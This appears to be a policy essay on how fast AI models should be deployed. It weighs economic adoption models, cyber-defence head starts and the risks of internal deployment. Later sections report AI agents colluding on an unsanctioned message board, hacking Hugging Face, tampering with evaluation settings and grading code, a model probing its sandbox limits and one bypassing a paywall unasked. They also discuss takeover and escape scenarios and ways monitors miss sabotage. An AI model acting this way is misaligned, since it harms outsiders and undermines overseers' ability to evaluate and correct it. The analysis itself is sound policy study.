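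The numerical example starts with a 20% probability that the new technology will cause a disaster. It assumes that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half the sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

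Faster progress can justify slower adoption for two reasons. The potential damage grows with the technology, and when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of it. This holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. If the damage would be smaller, faster progress favours faster adoption.

The 40-year figure is no guide to AI policy because the example begins with a new technology that is no better than the old one. The formula therefore implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years. AI that is already useful would justify an earlier start. A more robust result is that firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Either would be more targeted than delaying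 a release for everyone.

### If only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that a regulator learns about harms through use. The model has two periods, and the regulator chooses the share x of the economy that uses AI in the first. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, with probability μ, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the regulator finds out during the first period with probability x. The regulator therefore learns nothing if nobody uses AI, and learns for certain whether AI is harmful if the whole economy does.

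If the regulator can undo adoption, it should choose full use or none. Full use is worthwhile if

μ ≤ (1 + w)b / (d + wb),

where w is the weight on the second period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoff formula gives a plus.) Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if μ ≤ b/d. Suppose the damage is eight times the benefit and both periods count equally. Learning then raises the highest acceptable risk from 12.5% to 22.2%. A regulator who puts the risk at 20% should adopt AI purely because that will show whether it is harmful.

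If adoption can't be undone, a regulator who expects AI to be worthwhile should be more careful, because full use might cause permanent harm. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good may still want to allow some use to learn from it, provided the estimated risk isn't too high.

Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning". He thinks it works for things like drugs and building codes, where tests predict real-world results fairly well, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. In schools, generative AI makes assessment harder and could demotivate pupils, but in the longer term it might give them personalised teaching. A laboratory test might detect these harms and miss the benefit. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard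 to assess without real use.

Acemoglu and Lensman concede that people might learn something from early adoption, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. So the two studies differ less on economics than on how people find out that a technology is harmful, which probably varies by harm.

### A worked example

Suppose full use of an AI system yields 10 per period. With probability 0.2, it also causes a loss of 80 per period until someone stops it. There are two periods, which count equally.

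If the company releases the system to everyone at once, a harmless system yields 20 in total. A harmful one yields 10 − 80 = −70 before the company withdraws it. The expected value is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−70) = 2.

A trial with 10% of users has a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the loss. If the trial reveals whether the system is harmful, the company releases it to everyone only when it is harmless. The expected value is then 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−7) = 7.4.

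Suppose the company waits for one period. If the truth becomes known over time without any use, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the truth becomes known only through use, the company knows no more in the second period than in the first. Full use would then have an expected value of 10 − 16 = −6, so the company never releases the system and gets 0.

Now suppose the harm is irreversible and the loss continues in the second period even after the company withdraws the system. Full release is then worth −14 and the trial 5.8. (If people can't stop using the system either, they keep the benefit too, and the values are −12 and 6.0.)

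| First-period choice | What reveals the harm | Value if the harm can be stopped | Value if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Full use | 2 | −14 |
| 10% trial | Any use | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 10% trial | Use, in proportion to the share of users | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Wait | Time | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | Only use | 0 | 0 |

The third row uses Gans's assumption that a 10% trial has only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful system. If nothing goes wrong in the trial, the estimated risk drops from 20% to about 18%, which is still too high for full use, so the trial produces a loss of 0.6 without leading to full use. For harm that can be stopped, a 10% trial beats full release only if its chance of exposing a harmful system is above about 61%.

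In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His formal result doesn't support this, but the advice is sound for many harms. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT‑4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a tenth of them had one conversation each, a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 500 times. Small trials reveal much less about harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as a change in what schools can assess.

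### When a stronger model is already in use

Both studies assume that whether AI is harmful has one answer for all versions. Acemoglu and Lensman let the technology improve every year, but they count ten years without observed harm from early versions as full evidence about later ones. In Gans's two-period model, the technology doesn't change. Under a selective slowdown, however, the public learns about one model while the company is already using a stronger one.

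To include this in the worked example, suppose the company tries out one model with 10% of users, learns whether it is harmful, and then has a stronger successor to release to everyone. With probability r, the finding also holds for the successor. Otherwise, the successor has its own 20% chance of being harmful. If we keep the same benefits and losses for simplicity, and assume harm can be stopped, the trial followed by release of the successor is worth 12.8r − 5.4. That is 7.4 if the finding is certain to hold for the successor, but only 1.0 if r is one half. If r is below about 42%, the company would do better to release neither model than to follow this plan. Whatever the value of r, it could still get 7.4 by releasing the model it had tried out to everyone instead of the successor, but the public would then remain one model behind.

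A long release delay probably lowers r, because outsiders spend the delay studying a model that resembles the newest one less and less. However, a low r also weakens the case for releasing early to learn, since even lessons learned quickly may not apply to the next model.

Lessons about people seem to last longest, because someone who wants to advertise a fake medicine will want to use a stronger model for it too. Lessons about a model's own behaviour are less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their isolated computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way round them. No amount of public experience with the earlier models would have shown how this one behaved, because they lacked its persistence.

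In its statement of its iterative deployment doctrine, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI hasn't abandoned iterative deployment, but it clearly no longer considers learning from the last release sufficient.

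### Learning without a public release

OpenAI discovered the persistent model's behaviour during limited internal use. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Staff found that improving the model on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real work. Internal use can therefore provide some of the learning that Gans attributes to adoption, with the advantage that it involves the newest model.

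Internal deployment provides less information about customers, because employees are few and unusually expert, and they have little reason to use a work tool to write medical spam or seek comfort after a divorce. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly pairs internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse at scale.

Outside partners can look for problems that employees miss, as the researchers who studied GPT-2 did. But the company chooses these partners, and they may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, which would reduce both problems. Even then, a staged release may not reveal every way people will use a model.

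Internal testing can also harm people outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face had not joined those tests but bore some of the harm from them.

### Harms that people did not choose or cannot undo

The users who received the flattering version of GPT-4o had not agreed to test it. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Restoring the old version fixed the product but couldn't undo what users had already done on the chatbot's advice. The economic calculations add everyone's gains and losses together, so a positive total can hide serious harm to a few people.

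OpenAI promised to consider an optional early test phase, in which it would at least ask users for consent. But volunteers may be less vulnerable than the people most at risk, so the company would still miss some harms. Another approach is to make companies liable for harm, which Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Liability would give a company a reason to stop a bad release quickly, but it does little for someone who can't prove what caused the harm.

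Both studies also assume that damage is proportional to use, so that a trial with a tenth of the users risks a tenth of the loss. That assumption fails when one person can do all the damage, as with a biological weapon. If any release of a harmful system causes the full loss of 80, the 10% trial in the worked example is worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (1 − 80) = −7, which is worse than full release and much worse than releasing nothing. If the loss were permanent, the lesson would also come too late to help. For such harms, who the users are and which abilities they get matter more than how many users there are, so partner access and blocks on dangerous subjects make more sense than a small random trial. Early release in steps is better for problems like spam and flattery, because they grow with the number of users and a company can usually stop them within days.

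## Misuse: whether a delayed release helps defenders

The strongest case for delaying a public release while development continues also depends on partner access. If a bank can use a new model to find security holes in its software months before criminals can, it may be able to fix them in time. The delay then helps even though the developer is already training a stronger model. How much it helps depends on how long the holes take to fix and whether criminals can get a similar model elsewhere.

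### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can prepare defences. Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards. She shares their worry but thinks an indefinite ban would fail, because the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls so quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government enforcing the ban would therefore have to watch more people every year.

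*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More organisations can afford to train a model to a given level (the access effect), and every organisation gets more from its existing budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first and stay ahead, while the capability later spreads to organisations with smaller budgets.

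Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $800 million to train, and the compute needed to reach that ability halves every eight months, as in an estimate Carlsmith cites. Training a model with the same ability would cost $100 million after two years and about $12.5 million after four. By then, a company that still spends $800 million could train a far more capable model.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting which models exist and who can use them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They would keep some restrictions but add adaptation, which means reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government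 Intervention?* is more critical of restrictions, which it calls brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

Toner supports delaying release as a mild, temporary restriction because it gives defenders more time to prepare. But the extra time only helps if people use it, and she warns that this would take several large, urgent projects for each threat.

### When the head start is long enough

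Let D be the time when defenders get a new capability, A the time when attackers get it, and P the time that defences take to prepare. A delay gives defenders enough time if

A − D ≥ P

and if the delay really moves A. Attackers will use whichever source comes first, either the company's own release at time R or something else at time O, such as a stolen copy, a rival's model or open weights. So

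A = min(R, O).

Delaying the release raises R, but it stops affecting A once R is later than O.

If nobody outside the company can use the model before its release, outside defenders and attackers get access to it at the same time. Delaying the release without giving partners early access therefore gives those defenders no head start with that model.

Suppose defenders get the model in month 0 and need eight months to prepare. In one case, nobody else can match the model for two years. In the other, an equivalent open-weight model arrives after six months whatever the company does.

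| Public release | Head start if no equivalent arrives for two years | Head start if an open equivalent arrives in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 0 |
| Month 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Month 6 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 8 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Month 12 | 12 months | 6 months |

Defenders need eight months to prepare, so a delay of eight months is enough if there is no rival, and a longer one only keeps the model from the public. If attackers can use the open model from month 6, no delay is enough. The company can still give defenders six months, but it gains nothing by waiting for twelve. If preparation took only five months, a five-month delay would work in both cases.

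An unfinished defence can still help. In six months, defenders could do three quarters of an eight-month job, and if they fix the worst flaws first, they may prevent more than three quarters of the harm. But an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

### How far open-weight models trail

Theft is hard to predict, but researchers can measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to 10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on company networks, one of which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because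 it has fewer of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from February.

The latest estimate of the lag on hacking, from October 16, is six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* bases it on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of four months across all subjects. The two groups use different tests, so the lag on hacking may not really have grown since July. But it could plausibly have grown, because in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, which left open models with further to go to catch up.

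Open models are improving quickly. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, Z.ai reports scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, released ten weeks later. CAISI scored another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, at 32%. Open models are also cheap to run. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated a cost per task of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later.

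With a lag of six or seven months, most new models fall in the table's last column. That lag is roughly the longest head start a delay can give outside partners who get access when the company announces a model, though theft or a careless rival could shorten it.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it limited access to selected partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports that the model had found flaws in every major browser and operating system, and that Anthropic feared anyone with access could exploit them.

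Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can reuse and volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14% of those reported to them and about 2% of the estimated total.

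The count understates how many flaws were fixed, because it was early and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now limited progress, and that finding them no longer did. So extra months of delay would have helped open-source projects less than extra people to fix the flaws.

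On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later, 63 days after the April announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public. From then on, Anthropic relied on safeguards rather than delay to keep the model's hacking ability from criminals. A public release moves A only if attackers can get past the safeguards.

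Comparable models were appearing elsewhere. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.5 to April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. By late June, a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had beaten Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI could still monitor its customers and ban those who misused these models, so releasing them did not necessarily help attackers.

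On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of tests and security work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anyone could download the weights from August 28 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The two weeks achieved little, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview had now arrived.

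Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was not quite as good. Z.ai's own figures put it slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%), according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was also January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced.

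If August 28 nevertheless counts as the date when attackers caught up, the head starts were as follows.

| Defenders | Earliest access | Longest possible head start |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 24 | 185 days |
| First Glasswing partners | April 7 | 143 days |
| Partners added in June | June 2 | 87 days |
| Defenders with no special access | August 28 | None |

P is roughly the sum of a month to check and report a flaw, the two weeks that Anthropic gives as the average time to fix a serious one, and the 45 days that the industry usually leaves for users to update before anyone publishes the details. The total is 89 days, or 165 if the fix takes 90 days, the usual limit before disclosure. The first partners had enough time for the two-week fixes but not for the 90-day ones, and those who joined in June were two days short even for the two-week fixes.

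Defenders in the last row could still install the fixes that partners produced, and Anthropic let some security professionals apply for access with fewer safeguards. Older public models also helped. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, many times the number that open-source maintainers had fixed with reports from Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code. Still, the table supports a complaint that Z.ai made when it launched GLM-5.3. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced tools, not just the customers of a few closed-model companies.

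Anthropic's decision probably delayed attackers. The company had no adequate safeguards in April, so a general release then would have given attackers the model 143 days before they could download GLM-5.3. The gain may have been smaller if criminals got around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Even so, the partners had time to repair some of the world's most widely used software, and the public waited only two months for most of the model's other abilities.

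### The PHP flaws

An episode in October 2026 tests whether defenders do better when many of them have strong models. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and its developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

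Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had yet reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

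This is decent evidence for broad access. Attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for nearly eight weeks and could have found the flaws first. Project Glasswing had run for over six months without leading to these fixes. Different people with different models search different code, and a programme with a couple of hundred partners can't cover all of it.

This evidence is limited, though, because researchers with special access might have found the same flaws, and a single good outcome is weak evidence of how often criminals find flaws first. Most of the danger also came after the discovery, when millions of site owners had to learn about the fix and install it. Attackers with strong models make that period more dangerous. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had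 published but not yet shipped, for about $1,000 each. So P has to include the time until users install a fix, and publishing the fix may itself help attackers.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The history of slow adoption supports Papadatos's view. For a hospital, D is the day its staff can use a model well, which may be years after they can buy it.

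### Why biology is different

A software flaw disappears once everyone installs the fix, but defences against biological threats take longer to build and are more expensive. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. If such a programme took three years, a six-month head start would cover one sixth of it. No plausible release delay would be long enough to complete these measures.

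However, most of this work doesn't require access to the dangerous model. It can start at time F, when someone can first see the capability coming, so the condition becomes A − F ≥ P. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do so. A three-year programme that started then would finish in 2028. Governments can therefore gain more time by acting on forecasts than by asking a company to hold back a finished model for a few months.

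Refusals also harm defenders less in biology than in security. A security engineer has to look for the same flaws as a criminal, so a model that refuses to discuss them hinders both. Someone who stockpiles masks or monitors sewage for viruses doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but that refusals can reduce the risk with less harm to defenders. Refusals do hinder some defenders, since vaccine researchers ask dangerous-sounding questions and the first version of Fable 5 diverted most of them. But a company can give approved laboratories access to the blocked capabilities and release the rest of the model to everyone.

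This works only while the company controls the model. People who download the weights can usually train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so open models may not trail by six months in biology. For biological risks, whether a company publishes the weights matters far more than when it starts selling a safeguarded model.

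### The near, medium and long term

These cases help test the view in *Beware delaying public deployment* that delay reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term and probably does harm in the long term.

The Mythos case supports the near-term claim, provided that defenders have access during the delay and nobody else gives attackers similar capabilities first. Yet the essay says that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Global catastrophe is too high a threshold for delaying a release. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Harm on that scale would justify a two-month delay even if it didn't endanger civilisation.

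The essay's argument for the medium term is that public use reveals what the risks are, as with spam written with GPT-3, and lets more people help with defence, as with the PHP audits. But delays can keep helping defenders for more than a year. If a company holds back every model for three months and shares each one with defenders, the defenders get three months with each new capability before its public release.

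Those three months may not be enough if AI research speeds up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that faster AI progress doesn't automatically speed up the people and institutions that have to respond. If every developer moved 1.9 times as fast, the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a lag of six and a half months would shrink to about 3.4. The quick repair in the Glasswing example would still finish just before attackers caught up, but the slow one would leave the flaw open to them for over a month longer than it does now. New models would also find new flaws before maintainers had dealt with the old ones. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes, which could shorten P as well. The medium-term effect is therefore unclear, and it probably depends more on the speed of repairs than on the number of people searching for flaws.

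The long-term claim is harder to test. The essay argues that the worst future misuse may involve technologies invented by superintelligent AI. If so, repairing software today will matter less than how well society handles the arrival of such AI, and the essay predicts that delayed releases will make society handle it worse. That prediction comes from the argument about misaligned AI and concentrated power, and the evidence on misuse doesn't establish it. Someone who rejects it can still expect a delay's protection to fade as cheaper models spread, but has little reason to think the delay will increase misuse in the long run.

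## Withheld models that do AI research inside the company

While a company withholds a model from the public, its researchers can use it to build a better one. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes this as the main danger of a delayed release. The essay was written in late June 2026, about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, while a US government order was keeping Fable 5 off the market.

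### The takeover argument

The author worries about two outcomes. An AI system might take power to pursue a goal that no human has, or it might take power on behalf of one person or a small group. The same steps lead to both:

1. A company starts using a new model internally. The model can do AI research on its own, and the company uses it to build a stronger successor.
2. The model's goals shape the successor's goals.
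3. The company releases the successor. If the successor has both the ability and the inclination to take over, it does.
4. If it doesn't, the company uses the successor internally, and the cycle starts again.

The author thinks a safety test just before release would probably come too late to prevent an AI takeover, even when the takeover happens after the release. Their example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project. In late 2027, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with goals its makers didn't intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost their chance to intervene.

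These steps are a reason to add earlier tests, but they don't make a delayed release harmful. A delay may do harm by keeping outsiders from seeing what the company's models can do. Someone has to intervene when a company first hands its research to a model. Legislators, voters and independent researchers could push for that, but they may not see the need if they can use only much weaker models. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the acceleration, while public models are months behind.

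The author also expects public release to spread powerful capabilities among more people, give safety researchers better models to study, and provide tools that could help people reason and coordinate. The author therefore tentatively advises against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down too.

### How much of the research AI already does

Bot Mutiny reports that METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Lorica adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

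Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for this forecast, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

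Fast research alone is not enough to support the takeover argument, however. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

A model that writes code under supervision has little chance to set its successor's goals. It has more influence if it writes the successor's training examples or grades the successor's answers, because training strengthens whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that if models can fully build their successors, shaping their behaviour becomes much more important. The company says it has not reached that point.

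A model can pass a flaw on to its successor by accident. For example, a grader that prefers flattering answers will train a flattering successor. The author also suspects that misaligned models' goals will persist more firmly than those of aligned models, presumably because an aligned model would let people change it. This conjecture seems plausible, but it makes the second step the least certain part of the argument.

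If flaws carry over, it matters how soon someone finds them. Suppose a company's staff miss a flaw that outside users would find after 30 days. The company uses the flawed model and its descendants to build successors, finishing one every 60 days, or every 32 days if research runs 1.9 times as fast.

| Delay before release | Day outsiders find the flaw | Successors finished by then, at one every 60 days | Successors finished by then, at one every 32 days |
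|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 days | 75 | 1 | 2 |
| 105 days | 135 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 395 | 6 | 12 |

Correcting one model is much easier than correcting a series of six in which each helped build the next. This is the best reason to think that delaying deployment can make misalignment worse, but it applies only to flaws that ordinary use reveals. Customers would notice flattery, for example, but would hardly notice a tendency to sabotage AI research, because few of them train AI models.

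### Whether a test before release would come too late

The author gives four reasons to doubt that people could stop the release of a misaligned superhuman system. It might behave well in tests and so appear safe. It might anticipate and counter people's plans, for instance by outmanoeuvring them in the political struggle over its release. Companies and countries in a race would want to use it for its extraordinary abilities. It might also escape from the company, or thieves might steal the weights and release it.

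Most of these reasons also suggest that the system is already dangerous inside the company, before any release, if it can deceive its testers, defeat its political opponents and escape from the company's computers. A reader commenting on the essay similarly guessed that internal models pose a much greater risk of takeover than released ones. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of controlling it. He puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down.

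The author does think that taking over from inside a company requires more capability than taking over after a release. There would then be a range of capability in which a model is dangerous if released but not if withheld, and a test before release can work within that range. If the range is seven index points wide, a company developing at Anthropic's recent pace passes through it in a little over three months. Withholding the model prevents a disaster during those months, but by the end of them the company has a system that can take over from inside. The delay helps much more if the company uses it to stop or slow development, which is the exception the author makes.

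This also limits the advice to release early, since releasing a model within the range could cause the takeover, so someone has to recognise when models are getting close to it. METR's later assessment is consistent with the author's low estimate of the risk from Mythos. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, though it thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

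### What can go wrong before release

METR's 2025 list of dangers includes a model that pursues unintended goals. Such a model might sabotage AI research, copy itself to computers outside the company, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, discusses similar risks, including that a model could corrupt its successors. Apollo Research's primer on internal deployment adds that a company could gain enormous power from its models without anyone outside noticing.

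Theft is a danger even if nobody is using the model. METR points out that a company can end the risks from selling a model or using it internally by stopping those uses. But as long as the company keeps the weights, someone can steal them. Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Delaying a release doesn't prevent theft and may make it more attractive, because nobody can buy access instead.

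In July 2026, models that OpenAI had not released broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers. On July 19, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

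The case shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the takeover argument, because the agents were in the unusual situation of having hacking tasks and seem, from METR's account, to have been pursuing better scores rather than power. The changes to OpenAI's evaluation settings are still worrying, because a company relies on evaluations to decide whether a model is ready and what to fix in the next one. A model that can tamper with them can therefore influence its successor, even if it is only pursuing a high score.

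Ordinary internal work can affect outsiders too. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic reported that Claude, without being asked to, got past a paywall in Georgia to collect vote counts during an internal statistics project. The counts were totals, and Anthropic says Claude did not access individual voters' records, so the harm was small. A rule about release would not have prevented either incident, and an earlier release could have prevented them only if customers had discovered the same tendencies first.

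### Whether a model unfit for the public is fit for research

Brinton argued in November 2026 that a model unsafe for the public is also unsafe to use for AI research. Patel made the same argument at greater length a week later. He compared a company that withholds a model but uses it for research to someone who thinks their dog is too dangerous for the park and so leaves it at home with a baby. He considers recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next, the most dangerous thing AI models will ever do. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with ordinary customers should trust it even less to design its successor.

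This argument is convincing if the company distrusts the model, but the company may distrust only its customers. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in 100,000 attempts to misuse it. If the public makes a million attempts, about ten succeed. A few thousand vetted employees may make none, and the model may have no harmful aims of its own. The company could then reasonably refuse to sell the model and still use it for research.

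Patel replies that the same monitoring has to work both for released models and for those used inside the company. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't catch a group of agents poisoning the training data for future models or weakening the sealed-off computers meant to contain them. He says the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

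This seems only partly right. Both kinds of monitor examine a model's work for signs of danger, so a failure in one is a reason to check the other. But they look for different things. Fable 5's filters react to the subject of a request, such as biology or hacking, and have to withstand people who keep rephrasing their questions. A research monitor has to recognise sabotage that looks like ordinary code. A company could be good at catching sabotage and still fail to stop every determined customer, so the two sets of problems overlap, but neither contains the other.

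The reply is much stronger if the model might be misaligned, because the model itself then makes the harmful attempts. If 1,200 agents each take 1,000 harmful actions and the monitor misses one in 100,000, it misses 12. Vetting employees doesn't reduce that number. A model with persistent harmful aims could also look for weaknesses in the monitor and raise its failure rate.

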